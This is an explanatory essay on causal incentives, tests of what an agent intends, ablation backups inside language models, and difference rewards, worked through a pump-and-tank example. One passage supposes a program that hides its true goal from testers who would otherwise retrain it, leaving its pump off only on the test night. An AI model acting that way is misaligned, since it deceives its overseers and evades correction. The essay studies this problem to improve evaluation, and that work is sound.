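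The criterion for value of control requires only a path from X to a utility. Before looking for one, we remove any arrows into the decision from observations that can't help the agent choose, given the decision and its other observations. R meets this criterion, as do H, K and Y, which is why the older definition included R.

A graph *admits* an incentive on X if it has a path from the decision through X to a utility. This means only that some equations compatible with the graph would produce the incentive. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues let each variable on the path copy the one before it and set everything else to zero. For K, this gives H = A, K = H, Y = K and U = Y, so the second pump starts whenever the first one does, and only the second fills the tank. These equations are compatible with our pump graph, but there is now an incentive on K because the controller can fill the tank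 only through the second pump.

The pump graph is also the same for every value of r, so it admits an incentive on Y even at r = 1, where the equations show there isn't one. The presence of a path therefore doesn't establish an incentive, although a missing path rules one out.

Designers can use the negative result to rule out an unwanted incentive. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a program chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the graph allows an incentive to influence opinions. The program might, for instance, show posts that arouse strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original opinions predicts. No path then leads from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, though the program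 is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like.

This works only if the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts on opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data from users who each saw only one post. The redesigned program could still change people's opinions by accident, because the definition doesn't cover side effects. Similarly, starting the main pump wears it out, but the controller has no incentive to control the wear if it doesn't affect the utility.

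A reliable backup removes an incentive less securely than a missing path does. At r = 1, the controller has no incentive to control whether the tank fills, but at r = 0.99 it has one again, worth 0.1. This may be too small to affect its decision while electricity costs 1, but we can't learn that from the graphical criterion. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't compare the strength of different incentives. The designer also has to know the causal relationships, although many of these follow from the design of the agent and its reward.

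### Two sensors that report the same fact

Backups can also duplicate the information an agent bases its decision on. A policy *responds* to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision in some circumstances. There is a response incentive on the variable if every optimal policy responds to it.

So far, the controller has had no response incentives, because these require information to reach the decision and it hasn't been able to observe anything. Under the 2019 definition, it would still have an "observation incentive" on the standby's readiness, because checking it first raises the expected utility from 9 to 9.8 when r is 0.8. Carey and colleagues object that, by the same definition, a pilot has an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors are irreparably broken.

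Suppose the waterworks now has two identical sensors, S1 and S2, each of which always shows correctly whether the standby is ready:

- S1 = R
- S2 = R

The controller sees both readings, and r is still 0.8. One optimal policy uses only S1 and starts the main pump if S1 shows that the standby isn't ready. Intervening on S2 doesn't change this policy's decision. Another optimal policy uses only S2. Neither sensor has a response incentive, because for each there is an optimal policy that doesn't respond to it.

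But there is a response incentive on the standby's readiness. If we change R, both readings change, and every optimal policy makes the opposite decision. Disconnecting one sensor leaves the best expected utility at 9.8, whereas disconnecting both reduces it to 9. The same is true of the miswired pumps, where switching off either one leaves the tank full. Halpern's definition could treat the two pumps as a joint cause, but Everitt and colleagues define response incentives for one variable at a time, so their definition doesn't cover the pair of sensors.

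The graph admits response incentives on both sensors as well as on R. To apply the graphical criterion, we again remove the arrows from observations that can't help, then look for a path from the variable to the decision. The graph doesn't show that the sensors are perfect copies, so we can't remove either sensor's arrow. If each sensor were right only nine times in ten, with independent errors, the only optimal policy would respond to both. When both sensors show that the standby is ready, the probability that it is ready is about 0.997, and the controller should leave the main pump off. When they disagree, the probability is still 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the controller should start the main pump.

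In Everitt and colleagues' example about fairness, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In their model, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. The program is given the student's school but not their race. Everitt and colleagues call a decision counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute such as race would change it, and they prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this way exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. The example has a response incentive on race, and they suggest removing it by withholding the high school from the program.

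But suppose the application form also includes a bus route that identifies the school just as well. Neither the school nor the bus route would have a response incentive, although race still would. An auditor who checked the form one item at a time would find nothing that an optimal program had to use, and hiding only the school wouldn't make the predictions fair. The auditor would have to test for a response incentive on race itself.

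### Several decisions and several agents

Everitt and colleagues restrict their definitions to a single decision. This is enough for a program that makes one prediction at a time or for the choice of a whole policy at once. To apply them to one decision among several, we have to fix what happens at the others.

Hammond and colleagues do this for a game in which a human and a robot receive the same rewards, but only the human knows what produces them. They suppose that the human has acted twice and the robot once, so only the robot's next action remains to be decided. The graph then admits a response incentive on the human's preferences, because these preferences affected the human's latest action, which the robot observed. It also admits a control incentive on the next state of the environment. They keep the 2021 definitions, except that they state explicitly that some alternative decision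 must make a difference.

*MONA* (2025) applies the control criterion to each action in a long sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward over time, so an action can be rewarded for its effects on every later state. The proposed method instead trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper's theorem states that an ordinary agent has control incentives on all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained by the new method has them only on the current step's state, reward and approval. The claim about the new method is a guarantee, because no path leads to the later steps' rewards. For the ordinary agent, the proof shows only that the graph *admits* those incentives. They might be absent if a backup secured every later reward whatever the agent did now, even though the paths would still exist.

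When agents can act as backups for each other, an agent's incentive may depend on which of the others it expects to act. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a concept from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch that describes this dependence. One decision strategically relies on another if changing the policy at the second can change which policies are optimal at the first.

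For example, suppose an engineer decides each afternoon whether to service the standby, which costs 0.5. The standby is ready that night if the engineer has serviced it and out of order otherwise. The controller doesn't know whether the engineer has done so. Both want to maximise the value of the water minus the total costs:

| | Controller starts main pump | Controller leaves it off |
|---|---|---|
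| Engineer services the standby | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Engineer doesn't | 9 | 0 |

Each decision strategically relies on the other. If the engineer always services the standby, the controller should leave the main pump off. The controller then has no incentive to control whether the tank fills, because it would fill either way. The engineer does have that incentive, because the tank would be empty without the service. If the controller always starts the main pump, the engineer should skip the service, and the incentives are reversed. Both arrangements are stable, because neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The first is worth 0.5 more. The graph and the equations are the same in both, so they don't determine which agent has an incentive to control the tank.

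Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) also combine causal models with strategic choice in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, but they use Halpern and Pearl's account of causation to analyse what agents' decisions cause. They turn a structural causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on an agent's variable. Such a model could help us establish whether the engineer's or the controller's act filled the tank on a given night. To find out who had an incentive to fill it, we would still need to know what each expected the other to do.

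## How can an experiment show what a trained agent is acting for?

An incentive describes what a reward favours, but training may produce a program that pursues something else. A program that starts the main pump every night might do so to fill the tank, to keep the main pump running, or because starting it was the right choice on almost every training night. The tank fills in all three cases, so watching the program on ordinary nights doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

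*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an act if another act would be just as good for the agent, were it also certain to bring about that outcome. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to burn the garage, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

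Halpern's test for actual causation reverses the act and can hold a backup fixed to see whether the outcome changes. The intention test also reverses the act, but it holds the outcome fixed to see whether the agent still prefers its act.

The test also covers outcomes that an agent wants only as a means to something else. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If it were certain to have beans, it could skip getting them, so it intends to have them. It intends to stay switched on for the same reason.

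### Several reasons and different nights

This simple version fails if an agent has more than one reason. Suppose the standby is out of order, and the main pump will seize up unless it runs tonight. A full tank is worth 10 to the controller, preventing the seizure is worth 3, and electricity costs 1, so starting the pump is worth 12 and leaving it off is worth 0. If the tank were certain to fill anyway, the controller would still start the pump, because leaving it off would be worth only 10. It would also start the pump if the pump were certain not to seize, because leaving it off would then be worth only 3. By the simple version, the controller is therefore acting for neither outcome. But if both outcomes were certain, leaving the pump off would be worth 13, and the controller would not start it.

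Ward and colleagues therefore let us guarantee several outcomes together and count the agent as intending each of them, provided the set is as small as possible. If starting the pump also lights a lamp that the controller doesn't care about, adding the lamp to the set changes nothing, so the controller doesn't intend to light it.

Their last refinement deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine happens to choose the minefield at random. The spy wanted this outcome but didn't bring it about. The final definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in certain *settings*, where a setting is one combination of values for the exogenous variables. An agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes in a set of settings if:

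Expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative policy, with those outcomes guaranteed in those settings

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would do. "Guaranteed" means that the outcome variables take the values they would have had under the chosen policy.

Both utilities depend on the agent's own beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he doesn't know who the pedestrian is.

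### What changed from the earlier definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already defined intention by a similar comparison. First, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if some alternative act would be as good once that variable, perhaps along with others, is fixed at the value the agent's act would give it. Second, the agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if no other value that could result from the act would be better. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails, because survival was a possible result and a better one.

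Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that the outcome be the best one possible. Suppose a program chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is better for the program than anything it can achieve by its choice of video. Under the earlier definition, the program intends only the watching that happens while the user is asleep, which it can't influence. If outcomes are instead guaranteed in some settings and not in others, the program counts as intending the watching that its choices bring about, and not the watching that happens during sleep.

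In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) also finds the requirement extreme, because an outcome can be good enough without being the best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly concede this. They think someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize but doesn't intend to, and that the buyer might hope for any large prize.

Both definitions leave open which alternative acts to consider, and the choice can change the verdict. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist can support five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 after the cost. If the second programme supported five schools instead of two, it would be worth 9, so compared with the second programme,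 he intends only to support the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics, because five free schools alone or four free clinics alone would be worth less than 8.

Neither definition treats a side effect as intended if the agent foresees it but doesn't want it. If the controller starts the main pump for the water, knowing that a crack in the tank will flood the neighbour's cellar, the flood isn't intended. There are often legal reasons to count such effects as intended anyway. In Ashton's main example, the owner of a plane blows it up in flight for the insurance money. The owner doesn't aim to kill the people on board, but English law allows a jury to find intention if the defendant knew that death was virtually certain.

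Ashton calls this oblique intent and adds it to the formal definition. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability is above some threshold, either given the act or given that the act achieves its aim. The second option covers a bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, because the deaths are certain if the plan works. This condition doesn't depend on what other acts would have caused, so a controller who starts the pump with some aim can obliquely intend the flood even if the standby would have flooded the cellar anyway.

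### Three controllers who start the main pump

We now return to the usual values, where a full tank is worth 10 and starting the main pump costs 1. Three controllers start the pump with different beliefs about the standby:

| | Has never heard of the standby | Thinks r = 0.8 | Knows r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the main pump | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Leave it off, with a full tank guaranteed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
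| Acting to fill the tank? | Yes | Yes, for nights when the standby isn't ready | No |

The first controller intends to fill the tank, even if the standby is in fact ready and the tank would have filled anyway. It also intends the main pump to run, as a means of filling the tank.

The second controller gains nothing from a guarantee on nights when the standby is ready, because the tank will fill anyway. A guarantee on the other nights is enough to raise the value of leaving the pump off from 8 to 10, so the smallest set of settings contains only those nights. Under the newer definition, then, if the standby is ready tonight, the controller has not intentionally caused the tank to fill, although it started the pump for the same reason as on any other night. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition counts it as intending a full tank on both kinds of night. The older definition seems to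 give the better account of the agent's reasons here, because the newer one also depends on whether the act made a difference.

Requiring the smallest set of settings can even exclude nights when the act did make a difference. Suppose the standby fails on 15 per cent of nights from a blown fuse and on 5 per cent from a jammed motor. A guarantee on the fuse nights alone raises the value of leaving the pump off to 9.5, which is above 9, so the smallest set leaves out the jammed nights. A guarantee on the jammed nights alone raises it only to 8.5. Under the definition, the controller therefore fills the tank intentionally when the fuse has blown but not when the motor has jammed, which seems arbitrary.

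The third controller isn't acting to fill the tank. With the usual values, starting the pump would be a mistake, because leaving it off is already better without any guarantee. If the controller isn't making a mistake, it must value something else, such as the bonus of 2 for filling the tank itself. Starting the pump is then worth 11, and leaving it off is worth 10. Guaranteeing a full tank doesn't raise the value of leaving the pump off, but guaranteeing that the main pump runs raises it to 12, so this controller is acting to run the main pump.

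### How intention relates to causes and incentives

Ward and colleagues state a theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Their proof uses an empty witness, so it would show the stronger result that the outcome depends on the decision. They infer that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

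That inference seems to fail if the agent has a reason to keep the backup idle. Suppose r = 1, and the standby is so noisy that running it lowers the controller's utility by 3. Starting the main pump is then worth 9, and leaving it off is worth 7. With the main pump off, guaranteeing only a full tank changes nothing, because the standby fills the tank anyway. Guaranteeing only that the standby stays off leaves the tank empty, which is worth 0. Guaranteeing both is worth 10, which is more than the 9 from starting the main pump. By the formal definition, the controller therefore intends both a silent standby and a full tank, though the tank would have been full either way.

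The proof assumes that guaranteeing an outcome makes no difference if the outcome would have occurred anyway, which is false once a second guarantee has disabled the backup. The decision is still an actual cause by Halpern's 2015 definition, with the idle standby as the witness. The example therefore refutes the stronger claim about dependence but not the theorem.

This is the result we want in Frankfurt's case. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intends to kill Smith even if he is certain that Black would succeed. If Jones wants Smith dead and would much rather poison him than shoot him, the calculation is the same as for the noisy standby. He intends both to kill Smith and to avoid the shooting.

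Ward and colleagues also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. With particular numbers, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. At r = 0.95, the controller leaves the main pump off, which is worth 9.5, and has an incentive to control whether the tank fills. But suppose we start the pump and let the tank fill only on the nights when it would have filled with the pump off. Starting is then worth 8.5, still less than 9.5, so the controller doesn't leave the pump off to fill the tank. It leaves the pump off to save electricity, since starting would be worth 10 if electricity were free.

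### A known backup as a probe

The third controller suggests an experiment in which we let a program learn that the standby is always ready, penalize it for using electricity, and see whether it still starts the main pump. If it does, and it isn't making a mistake, a full tank can't be its only reason.

The yes-or-no result can mislead us about an agent with several reasons. The controller whose main pump might seize would still start that pump with the standby ready, because starting it is worth 12 and relying on the standby is worth 10. Yet a full tank was one of its reasons when it had no standby. Varying the price of electricity gives more information. This controller starts the pump at any price below 13 when the standby is disconnected, but only at prices below 3 when the standby is ready. The difference of 10 is the value it places on a full tank, and the remaining 3 must come from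 something else.

The price of electricity should never be zero. If electricity is free, a controller whose only goal is a full tank has no reason to stop turning on the pump and may continue out of habit.

The backup must also produce the outcome we are testing and nothing else the agent might be acting for. Suppose either pump lights a lamp on the control panel, and training has produced a program that acts to light the lamp. It will no longer start the main pump once the standby is ready, just like a program that acts to move water. We could tell the two programs apart with a dummy standby that lights the lamp but moves no water.

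### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

We often don't know a trained agent's utility function. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based only on behaviour: an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. The two definitions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy after any intervention and abandons its original policy whenever another is just as good.

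Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In ordinary training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) put the coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places took the nearby coin and no longer headed for the end, so by the behavioural definition it had been acting to get the coin. Ward and colleagues admit that a full test isn't feasible, because it would have to check every smallest set of outcomes that includes getting the coin.

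They then test GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding sentences to its prompts. In one test, they told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple, GPT-4 went back to hinting at a yellow fruit. This control shows that mentioning just any fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints.

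In a longer version of the experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". Once the user did, it tried to get them to say "banana". By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

Another test is less convincing. A user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. But a first-aid manual with separate pages for the two situations would give the same two answers without having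 any goal. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

Each GPT-4 result is a single exchange, without a success rate, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether a reply's meaning had changed. These examples show how to run the test, but they don't measure how reliably GPT-4 pursued any goal.

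One exchange shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order* to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

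### Whether the agent believes the guarantee

The explosives exchange illustrates a general problem. Researchers intend to change one variable, but the agent may infer other things from the change or may not believe it.

Suppose researchers tell the controller that the standby is certain to run. The controller assigns an 85 per cent probability to this being true, and expects the standby to fail otherwise. Leaving the main pump off is then worth 8.5 and starting it is worth 9, so the controller keeps starting it. This makes it look like an agent that isn't acting to fill the tank. It would be safer to let the controller observe the standby filling the tank on many nights before the test.

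An agent that recognises the test can produce the opposite error. Suppose a program gets a bonus from running the main pump but expects researchers to retrain it if they discover that it is acting for the bonus. It leaves the main pump off on the night they announce a perfect standby, then starts it again on ordinary nights. The researchers wrongly conclude that it was acting only to fill the tank. They make this mistake because their causal model omits whether the program is being tested, which affects its choice. The program may still be choosing optimally every night. One precaution is to compare nights when the standby is working with nights when it is out for ordinary repairs, as long as the nights don't differ in other ways.

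The assumption that the agent always adapts optimally can also fail when its training was too narrow. A program trained only on nights when the standby was out of order has had no chance to learn what to do when the standby is ready. If it keeps starting the main pump, it may be acting out of habit rather than pursuing another goal. The behavioural definition doesn't distinguish these, but a designer would want to, because more varied training might be enough to break a habit.

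### When removing one thing changes nothing

Researchers can also remove something, rather than guarantee an outcome, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A backup can spoil this kind of experiment, even though it helps when researchers guarantee an outcome. For example, a researcher who covered the controller's two identical sensors one at a time might conclude that the controller ignores the standby's readiness, when its decision depends completely on that readiness.

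The same thing happens inside neural networks. A language model passes information through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. Researchers often test a component by *ablating* it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its average output or its output on an unrelated prompt. Like do(H = 0), this intervention can activate a backup.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and ablated one layer at a time. They compared the total effect of each ablation, measured with later layers free to respond, with its direct effect, measured with every other layer held at its original output. The two often differed greatly. The response was strongest when they ablated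 middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the score that the model's preferred next word had lost.

Part of this compensation came from attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words. When one was ablated, a later one contributed more. The rest came from layers near the end of the network that normally lower the score of the leading word but lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found these backups in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Researchers had previously suspected that dropout caused such backups.

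Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies these backups as preemption and warns that symmetric overdetermination would be harder to detect. If each of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum alone, removing either one barely changes the third, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would miss both. At the time, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of this in a large language model. Components' effects often add together, and then removing any one component has some measurable effect.

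An experimenter can also miss a cause by looking only at the final output. Mueller re-examined a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis had found a feature that promotes the next number but had not found what activated it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the predicted word, and found a chain of earlier features that detected single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Similarly, an engineer who checks only whether the tank is full will miss the effect of the controller's decision on the main pump.

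### Removing, restoring and holding fixed

There are several ways to look for causes that a single removal misses, each with its own errors. The table applies them to tonight's pumps, where the standby stays off, and to the miswired pumps, which both run.

| Method | Main pump, tonight | Standby, tonight | Either pump, miswired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone | Missed | Not counted | Missed |
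| Remove both pumps | Counted | Wrongly counted | Counted |
| Remove it and hold the other as it was | Counted | Not counted | Missed |
| Restore it alone when neither is running | Counted | Wrongly counted | Counted |

Removing components together finds redundant causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components needs 1,000 tests to remove each one singly and 499,500 to remove every pair, and nobody could test every larger set. Joint removal can also make a component look like a cause when it was only a backup. For example, a tank stays empty if we disable both its main pump and its standby, even if the standby supplied none of the water when both pumps were working.

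*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduces the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. It removes that set and then tests which of the remaining components have become important. In the pump example, this would identify the standby as a backup for the main pump. It would help less with the miswired pumps, because removing them one at a time gives no starting set.

Some searches of this kind find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the connections that four models use to represent whether something is animate. When the whole set of connections identified in each model was removed, the same search method found almost nothing else that could do the job. This shows that we shouldn't assume every important component has a strong, compact substitute, though there could still be a backup that is spread thinly over many connections or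 that a different search method would find.

Researchers can also reverse the procedure by restoring a component. They start with a run in which the model fails, put back one component's output from a successful run, and see whether the right answer returns. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal can't find every member of a group in which any one component is enough, while restoration can't find every member of a group in which all are needed. For example, if the tank fills only when a pump is running and a valve is open, restoring the pump while the valve is shut has no effect. Mueller recommends using both procedures. However, restoration shows what a component could do, not what it did. Restoring the standby alone would fill the tank, so this method also counts the standby as a cause of tonight's water.

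Holding the backup fixed avoids that mistake, and it takes only one test per component if we hold every other component fixed. The method fails for the miswired pumps, because the other pump keeps running. It can also credit a component whose contribution never reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two simple networks. If we add numbers, the first component in each contributes 5.

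| | Backup | Eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Second component, normally | Adds 0 | Subtracts 5 |
| Output, normally | 5 | 0 |
| Output if we remove the first component | 5 | 0 |
| Output if we also hold the second fixed | 0 | −5 |

Removing only the first component doesn't change the output of either network. Removing it while holding the second component fixed changes the output by 5 in both, though the first component's contribution had reached the output only in the network with the backup.

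Partial erasure seems to be common when models run normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In five of seven families of openly available models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, and reached −0.4 for some pairs. The pattern developed during training and was absent from the GPT-2 and Phi models.

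Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. If we ablate a layer in such a model, part of the correction disappears too, so the output changes less than the layer's direct effect suggests. So a small total effect doesn't by itself show that a backup took over. To tell a backup from an eraser, we have to check what the later layers were doing before the ablation.

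## What does a learning agent do if it is rewarded for the difference it makes?

A designer can reward an agent according to the result of a causal test, which gives the agent an incentive to raise that result. Designers mostly do this for groups of agents, because if ten programs share one reward, each program's reward also depends on what the other nine do, and it is hard for any of them to learn how much its own actions contribute.

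Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, worked on this problem for programs that route data through a network. They pay each agent a difference reward, which is the group's result minus the result had this agent not acted:

D = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with this agent's act replaced by a default)

G measures how well the whole group did. They call D "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

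An agent can't raise its difference reward at the group's expense. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in its act changes D and G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property *factored*. A team reward, which gives every agent all of G, is factored too, but the difference reward removes much of the noise from other agents' acts. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes an early experiment, averaged over 50 runs, in which agents reached the best possible result with either reward, but far sooner with the difference reward. Dividing the reward evenly among the agents gave poor results that got worse over time.

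### What happens to the standby in the subtracted term

We have to decide what the standby does when we remove the controller's act from tonight's pump example. Suppose the standby is always ready, a full tank adds 10 to the score and starting the main pump subtracts 1. The table shows the controller's reward under four choices.

| What we subtract from G | Start the main pump | Leave it off |
|---|---|---|
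| Nothing (team reward) | 9 | 10 |
| The result with the main pump off and the standby free to respond | −1 | 0 |
| The result with both pumps off | 9 | 10 |
| The result with the main pump off and the standby as it actually was | 9 | 0 |

In the first three rows, leaving the main pump off is better by 1, which is the right answer when the standby is certain to fill the tank. The third row is closest to Wolpert and Tumer's own formula, which sets to zero everything the agent's act could affect. They point out that the resulting combination need not be physically possible, and they count this as a strength because nobody has to work out how the system would have behaved.

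The last row holds the standby at its actual value, as Halpern's test for actual causation does. The controller's decision determines that value, so the subtracted term depends on the decision and the reward is no longer factored. The controller learns to start the main pump every night, the same mistake that resulted from Céspedes's rule of scoring acts by what they cause. Holding a backup idle in a reward is therefore harmless if we do it whatever the agent does, but not if we do it only when the agent has made the backup idle.

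### Two controllers and one tank

A second controller with its own pump now replaces the automatic standby. Either pump can fill the tank alone, running a pump costs 1 in electricity, and the controllers decide at the same time. If both start their pumps, the tank would have filled even if one of them had not, so each makes a difference of 0 to the water and incurs a cost of 1.

The table compares the difference reward with three others. The last three rows subtract only the controller's own electricity.

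| Reward to one controller | Both start | Only this one starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Difference reward | −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit for each actual cause | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With the difference reward, a controller should start its pump only if the other doesn't. Both arrangements in which exactly one pump runs are stable and give the group 9, the best possible result. But the reward doesn't determine which controller should stop.

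There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each controller starts its pump with the same probability p. Starting earns 9 if the other pump is off and −1 if it is on:

9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p

Leaving the pump off earns 0, so a controller's two options have equal expected reward when p is 0.9. Both pumps then run on 81 nights in 100, exactly one runs on 18, and neither runs on 1. The group's average result is 0.99 × 10 − 1.8 = 8.1.

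Two controllers that learn separately would probably not keep starting their pumps 90 per cent of the time. If one starts slightly more often than that, the other does better by never starting, and then the first should always start. But if the controllers are copies of one program and nothing distinguishes them, they can't divide the work this way, and 0.9 is the best probability they can share. Larger groups do worse. With ten copies, each starts its pump about 23 per cent of the time, and the tank stays empty on about 8 nights in 100.

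### Dividing the credit or giving it to everyone

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average amount an agent adds when it joins the group, taken across every possible joining order. Whichever controller joins first adds a full tank worth 10, and the second adds nothing, so each gets a share of 5. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists three properties of these shares. An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares add up to the value of the whole group's work.

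The third property, called efficiency, doesn't prevent waste. After paying for electricity, a controller that receives its Shapley share earns 4 if both pumps run and 9 if only its own does. It earns 0 if it leaves its pump off. Both controllers therefore always start their pumps, and the group gets 8 instead of the 9 it would get from one pump. With nine controllers, all nine would start, because a ninth of 10 is still more than 1, and they would spend 9 on electricity to get water worth 10.

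Giving full credit to every actual cause has the same effect at this price. If being part of a joint cause is enough for credit, each controller gets 10 when both pumps run, so together they get 20 for water worth 10. If running a pump costs 6, a Shapley share of 5 no longer covers the cost of running a second pump, but full credit of 10 does. Under full credit, both controllers would start their pumps, and the group would lose 2 because it would spend 12 to get water worth 10.

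### What an agent can learn from a zero

The difference reward is therefore better at preventing waste, but it can keep a redundant agent from learning its task. Suppose the second controller hasn't yet learned to operate its pump, and the first always fills the tank. The second controller's skill then has no effect on the water, so it learns only that trying lowers its reward by 1, and it stops trying. If the first pump later breaks down, neither controller can run the second. A Shapley share gives the second controller 5 whenever its pump could have filled the tank alone and 0 otherwise, so it learns to operate the pump.

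A designer who wants a trained backup and no waste could switch off the first pump on some training nights and signal to the second controller that it is off. On those nights, the difference reward is 9 for operating the second pump well and −1 for operating it badly. On other nights, the reward is still higher for leaving the second pump off.

Even without redundancy, rewards in a group can't in general be both factored and perfectly free of noise from other agents, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*.

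Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used a related method that avoids having to choose a default act. They subtract a counterfactual baseline, which is the average result over all the acts the agent might have chosen, with the other agents' acts held fixed:

Advantage = Q(all agents' acts) − sum over acts a′ of π(a′) × Q(the others' acts, a′)

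Here Q is a learned estimate of the group's future reward, and π(a′) is the probability that the agent chooses a′. Training makes acts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the other controller has started its pump and ours starts its own with probability 0.9. The group's reward is 8 if ours starts its pump and 9 if it doesn't, so the baseline is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1. The advantage is −0.1 for starting the pump and 0.9 for leaving it off. If electricity were free, both advantages would be 0, because the tank would be full either way.

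Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline doesn't change the average direction in which training moves the agent. It can only make the updates less noisy. They tested the baseline on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each program controlled one unit, with 35 trials per method. In four scenarios, the teams won an average of 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent of battles, compared with 83, 71, 76 and 39 per cent using an ordinary baseline that didn't single out one agent's act.

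### Credit among language models

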